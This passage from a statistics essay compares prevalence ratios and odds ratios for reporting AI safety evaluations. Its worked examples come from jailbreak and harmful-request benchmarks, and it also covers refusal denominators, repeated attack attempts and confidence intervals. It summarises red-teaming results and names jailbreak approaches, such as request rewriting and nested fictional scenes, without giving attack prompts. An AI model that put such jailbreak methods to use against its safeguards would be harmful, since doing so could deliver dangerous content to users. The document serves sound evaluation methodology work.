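A low failure rate for the reference model does not by itself guarantee that the two ratios will be close. Suppose the reference model fails on 5% of prompts. If the compared model fails on 10%, the odds ratio exceeds the prevalence ratio by 6%. If it fails on 50%, the prevalence ratio is 10 and the odds ratio is 19, an excess of 90%. Cummings calculated that when the reference rate is exactly 10%, the odds ratio is within 10% of the ratio of rates only if the other group's rate is at most about 18%, which is a ratio of about 1.8.

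One of Zhang and Yu's own simulated patient groups also shows the problem. The outcome occurs in 5% of unexposed people, well below the threshold, but the crude odds ratio is 9.4 and the crude ratio of rates is 6.5. The odds ratio is 45% larger because the outcome is common among exposed people, at about 33% (6.5 × 5%).

Zhang and Yu's conclusion has a second condition that the short form of the rule omits. They suggest correcting an odds ratio when the incidence is above 10% and the odds ratio is also above 2.5 or below 0.5. Rewriting the multiplier without p1 shows why the size of the odds ratio matters:

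OR/PR = 1 + p0 × (OR − 1)

At a reference rate of 10% and an odds ratio of 2.5, the right side is 1.15, so the odds ratio is 15% larger than the prevalence ratio. For the simulated patients, the right side is 1 + 0.05 × 8.4 = 1.42, close to the actual 1.45 (the published figures are rounded). A reader who has a crude odds ratio and the reference model's rate can use this formula to calculate the gap. When p0 is low, the gap is small only if the odds ratio is not too large.

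Even when both overall rates are low, the two ratios can differ widely within a category. Cummings gives invented data on traffic crashes in which 2.7% of people wearing seat belts died and 5.5% of those without them. Overall, the ratio of rates is 0.50 and the odds ratio is 0.49. But most of the deaths happened in high-speed crashes, which killed 25% of people wearing seat belts and 50% of those without them. In those crashes the ratio of rates is still 0.50, but the odds ratio is 0.33. A safety evaluation could have the same pattern if most of a model's failures came from one type of jailbreak, so a tester who breaks down the results by category should check the rates in each one.

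### A reference rate of 8% and an odds ratio of 180

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison that passes the 10% rule if a reader checks only the reference rate. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. For the US reference models the figure was 8%. The announcement gives the two rates but neither ratio. Recalculating from the rates:

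- Prevalence ratio: 0.94/0.08 = 11.8
- Multiplier: 0.92/0.06 = 15.3
- Odds ratio: (0.94/0.06)/(0.08/0.92) = 180

R1-0528 responded to malicious requests about twelve times as often as the US models did. (The phrase "12 times more likely" in the same announcement refers to a different test, in which attackers tried to hijack agents.) With a reference rate of 8%, no model can have a prevalence ratio above 1/0.08 = 12.5, so "180 times as often" would be impossible.

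The odds ratio is also much more sensitive to rounding. A published 94% could be anywhere from 93.5% to 94.5%, and a published 8% anywhere from 7.5% to 8.5%. Across those ranges, the prevalence ratio varies from 11.0 to 12.6, and the odds ratio from about 155 to about 212. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from DeepSeek's safe rate of 6%, because half a percentage point is a twelfth of that rate.

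Newer Chinese models may not show such a large contrast. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious hacking requests it was given, including those with a public jailbreak. If a model's failure rate under a jailbreak is low, the prevalence ratio and odds ratio comparing it with another low-rate model will again be close.

### Eight speech models, from a 7% gap to a 60% gap

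RedVox, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI models that accept speech, has a more ordinary range of failure rates than the extreme DeepSeek comparison. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, 2026) built it with 52 volunteer researchers, who adapted requests from two existing text benchmarks, one on dangerous topics such as crime, weapons and self-harm, and the other on stereotypes about social groups. The requests are in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and do not use jailbreaks.

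RedVox presents harmful content in two ways. In the speech condition, a volunteer reads the harmful part aloud and a short written question follows. For example, the volunteer says they want to buy an unregistered firearm, and the written question is how to do it. In the audio conditions, the whole request is written, and the model also receives a recording of silence, background noise or babble. Only half of the volunteers agreed to have their data released, which left 26 voices and 3,414 of the 6,118 entries.

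GPT-5.5 judged each response as safe, controversial or unsafe, and separately noted whether the model had understood the request. "Controversial" covers responses that are neither fully benign nor clearly harmful, such as advice on weapons that would be legal in some places. The recalculation below adds the unsafe and controversial percentages to get one harmful-output rate. It uses GPT-realtime2, the model with the lowest rate (1.1% + 3.2% = 4.3%), as the reference.

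| Model | Unsafe + controversial | Rate | PR | OR | OR exceeds PR by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime2 (reference) | 1.1 + 3.2 | 4.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4 + 7.5 | 10.9% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6 + 9.9 | 12.5% | 2.9 | 3.2 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 + 13.2 | 16.3% | 3.8 | 4.3 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4 + 12.4 | 17.8% | 4.1 | 4.8 | 16% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9 + 13.6 | 24.5% | 5.7 | 7.2 | 27% |
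| Phi4-Multimodal | 16.1 + 16.8 | 32.9% | 7.7 | 10.9 | 43% |
| Voxtral | 21.9 + 18.4 | 40.3% | 9.4 | 15.0 | 60% |

For Voxtral, the prevalence ratio is 40.3/4.3 = 9.37 and the odds ratio is 9.37 × 0.957/0.597 = 15.0. Savoldi and colleagues' regression, which holds the item and the speaker fixed, gives an odds ratio of about 30. Every comparison in the table has the same reference rate of 4.3%, well under 10%, so the gap between the two ratios grows from 7% to 60% entirely because the compared model's rate rises.

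The gap between the two ratios is much smaller when the two worst models are compared with each other, because their failure rates are high but fairly close. With Phi4-Multimodal as the reference, Voxtral's prevalence ratio is 40.3/32.9 = 1.22 and its odds ratio is 1.38, a gap of 12%. A reader who mistook the odds ratio for a prevalence ratio would still conclude that Voxtral is 38% more likely to produce harmful output, instead of 22%.

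These rates almost certainly exclude text-only requests, which Savoldi and colleagues tested separately. They do not say so outright, but the released entries consist only of speech and the three kinds of audio, and their regression for those four conditions has 27,312 observations, which is 8 models × 3,414 entries. Adding the text-only requests brings the total to 34,192, or 860 more per model. The open-weight models were generally safer with text alone, and Voxtral's rate was up to 20 points lower, so including text would probably lower the rates in the table and narrow the gap for the models at the bottom.

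Another reason for the reference model's low rate is that GPT-realtime2 misunderstood the request in 9.9% of cases and gave a harmless answer to something else. The recalculation counts these answers as not harmful because the user did not receive harmful content.

A larger prevalence ratio does not always come with a larger gap between the two ratios. If only unsafe responses are counted, the rates for Voxtral and GPT-realtime2 are 21.9% and 1.1%, and the prevalence ratio rises from 9.4 to 19.9. The odds ratio is (0.219/0.781)/(0.011/0.989) = 25.2, which is 27% higher than the prevalence ratio, down from 60% in the earlier comparison. The gap is smaller because Voxtral's own rate is lower.

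## Choosing the failure to count

Voxtral's prevalence ratio doubled when controversial responses no longer counted as harmful, even though neither model's responses had changed. The ratio therefore depends on where the tester sets the cut-off for harm. It also depends on whether the tester counts harmful responses or safe ones, keeps refusals in the denominator, and scores single responses or whole series of attempts.

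### Harmful responses or safe ones

Suppose one model gives harmful responses to 2% of prompts and the reference model to 1%. The prevalence ratio for harmful responses is 2.0. The models respond safely to 98% and 99% of prompts, so the ratio for safe responses is 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99. "Twice as many harmful responses" and "1% fewer safe responses" are both accurate, but few readers would guess that they describe the same test.

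Unlike the ratio of rates, the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal when we count safe responses instead of harmful ones, because each model's odds do the same. It is 2.02 for harmful responses and (0.98/0.02)/(0.99/0.01) = 0.495, or 1/2.02, for safe ones. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) write in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that statisticians usually see the lack of symmetry as a drawback of the ratio of rates.

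Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, asked in a 1958 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". Her answer, as Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps*, was to count the people who get ill or die if a treatment lowers the risk, and those who stay well if it raises the risk.

She reasoned from which people a treatment can affect. A vaccine can help only people who would otherwise have caught polio. If it never causes polio, the percentage drop in cases is the share of those people it protects. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, so the percentage drop in survivors is the share of those people it kills. The percentage rise in deaths doesn't give that share, because it divides the extra deaths by the number of people who would have died anyway.

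Researchers in other fields have found the same rule independently. The entomologist W. S. Abbott used half of it in 1925 to measure how well insect sprays worked, and the psychologist Patricia Cheng built a theory of causal reasoning on the same idea in 1997. Colnet and colleagues illustrate it with Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, playing reduces a person's chance of surviving the year to 5/6 of what it was, whether they were healthy or already very ill. But the ratio of death rates would be very large for healthy players and small for the very ill.

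The rule carries over to changes made to a single AI model. Take an output filter that blocks half of a model's harmful responses, and a jailbreak that turns half of its safe responses into harmful ones. Suppose each works equally well on two sets of prompts, one easy to refuse and one hard. (These numbers are invented.)

| Change | Prompts | Harmful before | Harmful after | Ratio of harmful rates | Ratio of safe rates | OR |
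|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Easy | 2% | 1% | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Filter | Hard | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| Jailbreak | Easy | 2% | 51% | 25.5 | 0.50 | 51 |
| Jailbreak | Hard | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 3.5 |

The ratio of harmful rates is the same on both sets for the filter, while the ratio of safe rates is the same for the jailbreak. A tester who reported only the prevalence ratio of harmful responses would conclude that the jailbreak works far better on easy prompts. The odds ratio differs between the two sets for both the filter and the jailbreak.

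This depends on two assumptions, which *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) calls strong. The change must push every response in the same direction, so the filter can never make a safe response harmful. Whether the filter works on a prompt must also be unrelated to how risky that prompt was beforehand. Real jailbreaks probably violate the second assumption, because they should work more easily on prompts that the model nearly answers anyway.

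Sheps's rule also requires a "before" condition, and two separately developed models don't have one. With the 1% model as the reference, the other model has a higher harmful rate, so the rule is to count safe responses. With the 2% model as the reference, the rule is to count harmful ones. Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend the switch relative risk, which applies the rule automatically. It gives 1 − 0.98/0.99 = 0.01 in the first case and 0.01/0.02 − 1 = −0.5 in the second. The first value would make the models look almost the same, while the second would make one look twice as safe as the other.

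So for an ordinary comparison of two models, the rule doesn't settle which outcome to count, and the choice has to depend on what readers want to know. People read safety evaluations to find out about harm, which is a good reason to count harmful responses. But if both models usually fail, as with the earlier rates of 85% and 95%, it is worth also reporting a ratio for the safe responses.

### The ceiling on the prevalence ratio

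The prevalence ratio's ceiling of 1/p0, which was 12.5 in the DeepSeek comparison, makes results from different benchmarks hard to compare. If the reference model fails on 1% of a benchmark's prompts and another model fails on 10%, the prevalence ratio is 10. On a harder benchmark where the reference model fails on 40% of prompts, a model that fails on all of them has a prevalence ratio of only 2.5. Ranking these results by prevalence ratio would make the 10% failure rate look much worse than the 100% failure rate.

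Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, point out that the usual confidence intervals don't account for this ceiling. In one of their examples, all 60 people in one group fall ill, compared with 5 of 60 in the other. The ratio is 12, the highest possible with that reference rate, but its 95% interval runs from 5.2 to 27.8. Some of the range above 12 is legitimate, because the reference rate is uncertain and the true ceiling may be higher. Chao, Wu and colleagues recommend checking the interval against the ceiling before reporting it.

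In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argue that the ceiling results from a deeper problem, which is that the ratio of rates mixes the strength of an effect with how common the outcome is. They say medical researchers should use the odds ratio instead.

Their main example is hypothetical. Suppose 77% of people with lung cancer smoke at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it. The odds ratio is (0.77/0.23)/(0.58/0.42) = 2.42. Now let the share of the population with lung cancer vary while those two percentages stay the same:

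| Population with lung cancer | Rate in smokers | Rate in others | Ratio of rates | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.9% | 5.7% | 2.24 | 2.42 |
| 50% | 57.0% | 35.4% | 1.61 | 2.42 |
| 90% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 1.11 | 2.42 |

Doi and colleagues conclude that smoking has the same effect in every row and that only the odds ratio reflects this. They also examined 140,620 trials from Cochrane reviews of medical treatments. The odds ratio was not associated with how common the outcome was, while the ratio of rates moved toward 1 as the outcome became more common.

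The odds ratio also has a practical advantage for prediction, because converting odds to a rate never gives more than 100%. With a prevalence ratio, the predicted rate can exceed that limit. If a model has a prevalence ratio of 10 on one benchmark and the reference model fails on 40% of another, multiplying the two gives an impossible predicted failure rate of 400%.

### Why the odds ratio does not solve the problem

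In the first reply, *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues disputed the claim that the odds ratio is "portable", meaning that it keeps the same value in populations with different baseline risks. In a second reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) called the original argument circular, because Doi and colleagues assume a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then find that it is constant.

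In the lung cancer table, for example, the 77% and 58% already determine the odds ratio, so holding them fixed guarantees 2.42 in every row. The argument also works in reverse. When the prevalence ratio is fixed at 2.0, as in the earlier table, the odds ratio climbs from 2.02 to 11 as the rates rise. By the same logic, this would prove that the odds ratio is the measure that depends on how common the outcome is.

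Only data can show which measure stays constant, and the answer differs from case to case. In figures that Colnet and colleagues give for drugs that lower blood pressure, about 1.5% of untreated patients at mild risk and 20% of those at moderate risk had a stroke within five years. The drugs multiplied the rate by 0.6 in both groups, while the odds ratio was 0.60 for patients at mild risk and 0.55 for those at moderate risk. Xiao and colleagues examined 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses and found that neither measure stayed constant in all cases.

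Doi's group kept its position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), which repeats that the odds ratio should replace the ratio of rates, with a conversion to risks at the end for interpretation. The paper also calls the danger of misreading the odds ratio trivial compared with the ratio of rates' lack of portability. That is hard to accept, because the misreading in the catheterization study reached the White House.

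A recent test of AI models allows a small check of portability. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, gave six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers scored a sample of the responses, which works out at 120 per model in each language. Here are two of the models, with both ratios recalculated from the published rates:

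| Language | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash (reference) | PR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 13% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23% | 12% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Yoruba | 41% | 6% | 6.8 | 10.9 |

Both ratios vary widely between languages, although the requests are translations of each other. Chance explains some of the variation, since Gemini's 6% is only about seven responses. But if the English odds ratio of 1.5 had also held in Yoruba, GPT-4o mini's rate there would have been about 9%.

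Xiao and colleagues make the stronger argument about portability. But Doi and colleagues are right that prevalence ratios from benchmarks with different base rates aren't comparable, so an evaluator should not rank or average them. Switching to odds ratios doesn't fix this unless there is evidence that the odds ratio is stable across those benchmarks. It is safer to report both models' rates on each benchmark. On a single benchmark, the ceiling on the prevalence ratio isn't a problem, because a ratio of 2.5 correctly describes a rate of 100% against a reference rate of 40%.

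### Where the line for harm falls

Voxtral's ratio doubles under the stricter definition because that definition excludes merely controversial responses, which made up about three quarters of GPT-realtime2's harmful responses (3.2 of 4.3 percentage points) but less than half of Voxtral's (18.4 of 40.3). GPT-realtime2's rate, which is the reference, therefore falls by a much larger proportion than Voxtral's. The stricter reference rate is also based on only about 38 harmful responses (1.1% of 3,414).

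A change of definition can even reverse a comparison. These are recalculations from the percentages that Savoldi and colleagues published for two other models in the same test:

| Counted as harmful | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Omni (reference) | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 3.1% | 3.4% | 0.91 |
| Unsafe or controversial | 16.3% | 10.9% | 1.50 |

Gemini looks slightly safer by the first definition and clearly less safe by the second. The first difference is only about ten responses and could easily be chance, so "no clear difference" would be a fairer reading of that row. The second difference is far too large to be chance. The odds ratio also reverses, from 0.91 to 1.59, so the comparison depends on the definition whichever ratio is used.

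The better definition depends on how the reader will use the result. Someone worried about weapons instructions has little use for a count that includes borderline remarks about gun law, but a company deciding whether a chatbot is fit for schools may care most about the borderline responses. The broader definition also has a practical advantage in this case, because people could apply it more consistently. Savoldi and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.65 (where 1 is perfect) when they separated unsafe from controversial responses, and 0.78 when the two counted as one category.

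### Refusals and misunderstood requests

Anyanwu and colleagues report two harmful-output rates for every model. Their attack success rate divides the harmful responses by all responses. Their "harmful content rate" divides the same harmful responses by only those in which the model did not refuse. In English, the choice between them reverses the order of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B:

| Denominator | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B (reference) | PR |
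|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 13% | 16% | 0.81 |
| Responses that were not refusals | 41% | 26% | 1.58 |

Gemini refused 69% of the requests and Llama 38%. Gemini gave roughly 15 harmful responses in 37 answers, and Llama roughly 19 in 74. Gemini gave slightly fewer harmful responses, but it gave half as many answers, so each answer was more likely to be harmful.

Both rates are correct, and the second is useful for studying what goes wrong when a model answers. But it is a misleading measure of safety because it excludes refusals, which are the main way a model avoids harm. If a developer trained Gemini to refuse another 20 requests that it currently answers harmlessly, its harmful content rate would rise from 15/37 (41%) to 15/17 (88%), even though it produced no additional harmful responses. A headline comparison should therefore keep refusals in the denominator.

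Misunderstood requests are a harder case. A model that fails to grasp a request and says something harmless hasn't hurt anyone, but it hasn't shown any restraint either. GPT-realtime2 did this in 9.9% of cases and Voxtral in 0.8%. Combining the two possible denominators with the two definitions of harm gives four prevalence ratios for the same pair of models, all recalculated from the published percentages:

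| Counted as harmful | All responses | Without harmless misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 21.9/1.1 = 19.9 | 22.1/1.22 = 18.1 |
| Unsafe or controversial | 40.3/4.3 = 9.4 | 40.6/4.77 = 8.5 |

The denominator makes little difference here, but it would matter much more in Yoruba. In that language, 41% of GPT-4o mini's responses were harmful, compared with 1% of Qwen3 32B's, a prevalence ratio of 41. But Qwen3 showed understanding of only 8% of the requests. Its rate of harm would probably rise if its Yoruba improved, so the ratio is almost no evidence about its safeguards. Anyanwu and colleagues recommend publishing the share of requests a model understood next to any rate of harm, which is better than leaving out the other requests without saying so.

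### One attempt or a hundred

So far, each response has counted once. Tests of jailbreaks often allow several attempts at each request and count the request as a success for the attacker if any of the responses is harmful. The rate is then a share of requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for independent attempts. If each attempt has probability p of producing a harmful response, all K attempts are safe with probability (1−p)^K, so:

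probability of at least one harmful response = 1 − (1−p)^K

For the two models with rates of 2% and 1% per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts per request | Compared model | Reference model | PR | OR | Ratio of log(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 1.91 | 2.12 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 63.6% | 39.5% | 1.61 | 2.67 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | 1.37 | 3.78 | 2.01 |
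| 500 | 99.996% | 99.3% | 1.01 | 161 | 2.01 |

Every row compares the same two models. As the number of attempts increases, both rates approach 100% and the prevalence ratio falls toward 1, while the odds ratio grows without limit. A tester who allowed 500 attempts could use the prevalence ratio to report that the models are practically the same, or the odds ratio to report that one has 161 times the other's odds of failing.

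In the last column, p is the rate after all the attempts. If r is the rate per attempt, then log(1−p) after K attempts is K × log(1−r). The ratio stays constant because K cancels when one model's value is divided by the other's. After 100 attempts, for example, the ratio is log(0.133)/log(0.366) = 2.01. Tsubota and Beppu call it the complementary log ratio and prove that it is always closer to the prevalence ratio than the odds ratio is. Evaluators can use it to compare tests with different numbers of attempts. When the rate per attempt is low, it nearly equals the prevalence ratio for a single attempt.

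Another way to remove the dependence on K is to count the attempts needed to get the first harmful response, as Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. If attempts are independent, the average count is 1/p, which is 50 for the first model and 100 for the second. Dividing the second average by the first gives the original prevalence ratio of 2.0.

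These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that every request is equally risky. Davidov and colleagues list several situations where attempts are not independent. A chatbot that regenerates an answer may take its earlier answers into account, an attacker may revise the prompt after each refusal, and the tools available to a model may change between attempts. At a temperature of 0, by contrast, a hundred attempts may be little more than copies of the first.

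Differences in risk between requests can distort the ratios more than dependence does. If the compared model's 2% comes from a 4% risk on half of the requests and no risk on the rest, then after 100 attempts it has failed on 98.3% of the risky half, or 49.2% of all requests. The reference model, with a 1% risk on every request, has failed on 63.4%. The prevalence ratio has fallen from 2.0 to 0.78, and the complementary log ratio has fallen to 0.67. No single ratio shows both that the compared model gives twice as many harmful responses and that a persistent attacker would get something harmful out of the reference model on more requests.

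Nguyen and colleagues' experiments show how much the number of attempts can matter. In their main test, Llama 2 gave no successful answer to any of 50 plainly worded harmful requests, according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When they sent each request 100 times, the same judge scored at least one answer as a success for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic, and judging 100 answers per request creates 100 chances for a mistake.

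They also compared two jailbreak methods on another model, Vicuna. A method that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one based on nested fictional scenes, a ratio of 2.0. But the rewriting method could use up to 25 responses per request, while the other method had one. When both had at most five, the rewriting method's success rate was 50 percentage points lower than the other's. The experiment also changed how the rewriting method searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving both sides of a comparison the same number of responses, and this advice also applies when comparing two models under the same attack.

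The right number of attempts per request depends on the threat. A rate per response suits questions about ordinary users, who mostly ask once. For an attacker who can retry freely, the share of requests that produce at least one failure in K attempts is more relevant, preferably reported for several values of K.

### Four decisions to make before seeing the results

A tester who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick whichever ratio looks best, even without meaning to. It is safer to write them down beforehand, in an order that lets each decision build on the one before:

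1. Choose the outcome. The tester writes down the rubric and the cut-off, and says whether the main ratio counts harmful or safe responses. A second cut-off is fine if the plan names it as secondary.
2. Choose the denominator. Refusals stay in. The plan should also say what happens to misunderstood requests, disputed labels and responses that never arrived because of a technical error.
3. Choose the attempts. This means the number per request, whether the wording may change between them, and whether the rate is a share of responses or of requests. Both models get the same allowance.
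4. Choose the reference model for a reason that exists before the test, such as being the version now in use. The RedVox recalculation used GPT-realtime2 because it had the lowest rate, which nobody could have known in advance. A model that comes first out of eight has often been a little lucky, and a reference rate that is too low by luck makes every other model's prevalence ratio too high.

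## Calculating the ratio and its uncertainty from test counts

Chance in the choice of prompts and in the models' sampling affects both measured rates, and therefore their ratio. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a tester repeated an evaluation many times with fresh prompts and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true prevalence ratio. Most benchmark papers don't include a confidence interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of over 400 such papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

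### Separate prompts for each model

Suppose models A and B each answered 500 different prompts, drawn at random from the same large pool. A gave 200 harmful responses and B gave 100. The standard interval uses the logarithm of the prevalence ratio, because an estimated ratio cannot fall below 0 but can land far above the true value. On the log scale, its distribution is closer to symmetrical. The standard error there is:

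√[(1−p1)/(n1p1) + (1−p0)/(n0p0)]

Here n1 and n0 are the numbers of responses, so n1p1 and n0p0 are the numbers of harmful ones. For A and B:

1. The log of the ratio is ln(2.0) = 0.693.
2. The standard error is √(0.60/200 + 0.80/100) = √0.011 = 0.105.
3. The limits on the log scale are 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.105, or 0.488 and 0.899.
4. Transforming back gives e^0.488 = 1.63 and e^0.899 = 2.46.

The prevalence ratio is 2.0, with a 95% interval from 1.63 to 2.46. If A is the reference model instead, the ratio is 0.5 and the limits are 1/2.46 = 0.41 and 1/1.63 = 0.61, so the choice of reference doesn't change the evidence.

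The standard error of the log odds ratio has a similar formula, √(1/200 + 1/300 + 1/100 + 1/400) = 0.144. The odds ratio is 2.67, with an interval from 2.01 to 3.54.

### The same prompts for both models

In a paired design, A and B answer the same 500 prompts, and the tester can count how often they fail together:

| | B harmful | B not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | a = 80 | b = 120 | 200 |
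| A not harmful | c = 20 | d = 280 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The totals are the same as before, so the prevalence ratio is still 2.0. But the variance of its logarithm (the square of the standard error) is now:

(b+c)/[(a+b)(a+c)] = 140/(200 × 100) = 0.007

The standard error is √0.007 = 0.084, and the interval narrows to 1.70 to 2.36.

The interval narrows because some prompts are hard for both models. If a random sample contains many of those prompts, both rates go up and the ratio changes less than either rate. The amount of narrowing depends on how much the failures overlap. If A and B failed independently, they would both fail on 0.40 × 0.20 × 500 = 40 prompts, so b would be 160, c would be 60, and the variance would be 220/20,000 = 0.011, the same as if the models were tested on separate prompts. The actual overlap of 80 prompts reduces the variance by 0.004.

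Accounting for pairing makes almost no difference to the confidence interval in one medical example. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) analyzes 60 matched pairs of patients with severe sepsis, where one patient in each pair also had a fungal infection. Both patients died in 22 pairs, only the infected one in 20, and only the other one in 8. The death rate without the infection was 30/42 = 0.71 times the rate with it, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.95. The formula for separate samples gives nearly the same interval, 0.53 to 0.97, because the number of pairs in which both died was close to the 21 expected by chance.

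Two language models probably overlap more than that, since the same requests are likely to be hard for both to refuse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the extra precision from pairing "free" and recommends pairing wherever possible. Pairing helps most when the two rates are close. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off and on. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the share of unsafe answers rose from 16.4% to 18.9%, a prevalence ratio of 1.15 (recalculated from those rates). A paired test on the prompts answered in both modes still detected a difference.

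A reader who has only the two rates can't calculate the paired interval, but can work out how much pairing could narrow it. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, grok-4's 20.2% and gpt-oss-120b's 8.0% correspond to about 121 and 48 harmful responses to the same 600 prompts. The formula for separate prompts gives an interval from 1.84 to 3.45 around the prevalence ratio of 2.5. If grok-4 also failed on all 48 prompts that gpt-oss-120b failed on, then b = 73 and c = 0, and the interval is 2.02 to 3.14. The actual paired interval has a width between the widths of these two, unless the models fail on fewer of the same prompts than chance would predict.

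A published p-value is sometimes enough to recover the table. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes/no data, compares b with c using the statistic z = (b−c)/√(b+c). The two rates give b−c, and the p-value gives z, so b+c = [(b−c)/z]². Hirji and Fagerland reconstructed the sepsis table this way from a p-value of 0.023. This method doesn't work when a paper reports only "p < 0.001". Testers can make the reconstruction unnecessary by publishing the four counts.

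The paired table also yields a second odds ratio:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence ratio | 200/100 | 2.0 |
| Marginal odds ratio | (200/300)/(100/400) | 2.67 |
| Matched-pairs odds ratio | 120/20 | 6.0 |

The matched-pairs odds ratio, b/c = 120/20 = 6, uses only the 140 prompts on which the models disagree. Its log has a standard error of √(1/120 + 1/20) = 0.24, so the interval is 3.7 to 9.6. The matched-pairs odds ratio is conditional, which means it compares the models' odds on the same prompt, whereas the marginal odds ratio compares odds calculated from their overall rates. The prevalence ratio, (a+b)/(a+c), would also be 6 only if the models never failed on the same prompt (a = 0).

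### Several responses to each prompt

One response per prompt can miss a model's typical behavior. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different labels across the 20 responses. Even at a temperature of 0, the label changed on 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because the judge was inconsistent. These figures include changes between partial and full compliance, so a yes/no label would change less often. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

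The extra responses make the analysis harder because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. Suppose A and B answer the 500 prompts ten times each and still have rates of 40% and 20%. An analyst who enters 2,000/5,000 and 1,000/5,000 in the formula for separate prompts gets an interval from 1.87 to 2.13, which is far too narrow for a claim about other prompts. If each model gave the same answer to a prompt all ten times, the tester would learn nothing new from the repeats, yet this interval would be about a third as wide on the log scale as the one from a single response per prompt.

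The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation. This is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if they always get the same label. With m responses per prompt, the variance of a model's rate is larger than the naive calculation suggests by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m−1) × intraclass correlation

With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. Each model's 5,000 responses therefore carry about as much information as 5,000/8.2 = 610 responses to separate prompts. The variance of the log prevalence ratio rises from 0.0011 to 0.0090. If the models' failures overlap as much as in the paired table, pairing reduces this variance by 0.004, as before, and the correct interval is 1.74 to 2.30.

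That interval is barely narrower than the 1.70 to 2.36 from a single response per prompt, despite ten times as many responses. Spending the same 5,000 responses per model on 5,000 different prompts would give 1.90 to 2.11. Repeated responses help more when a model often changes its answer to the same prompt. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which implies an intraclass correlation of 1/3. With 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

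The simplest correct method is to average within prompts first. For each prompt, the tester calculates the share of A's responses that are harmful (x) and the share of B's (y), and then uses these 500 pairs of numbers as the data. The variance of the log prevalence ratio is approximately:

(sum over prompts of (x/p1 − y/p0)²)/n²

where n is the number of prompts. This also works with one response per prompt. In the paired table, the 80 prompts on which both models fail contribute (1/0.40 − 1/0.20)² = 6.25 each, the 120 on which only A fails also contribute 6.25 each, and the 20 on which only B fails contribute 25 each. The sum is 1,750, and 1,750/500² = 0.007, as before.

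Many testers use a cluster bootstrap instead, which needs no formula for the variance:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, allowing the same prompt to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the responses to each drawn prompt together, from both models.
3. Calculate both rates and their ratio.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratios as the interval.

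*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) uses 5,000 such draws, keeps the responses from all three random seeds together, and compares both methods on the same draws. Drawing single responses instead of whole prompts would again give the narrow interval of 1.87 to 2.13. Drawing prompts separately for each model would lose the benefit of pairing.

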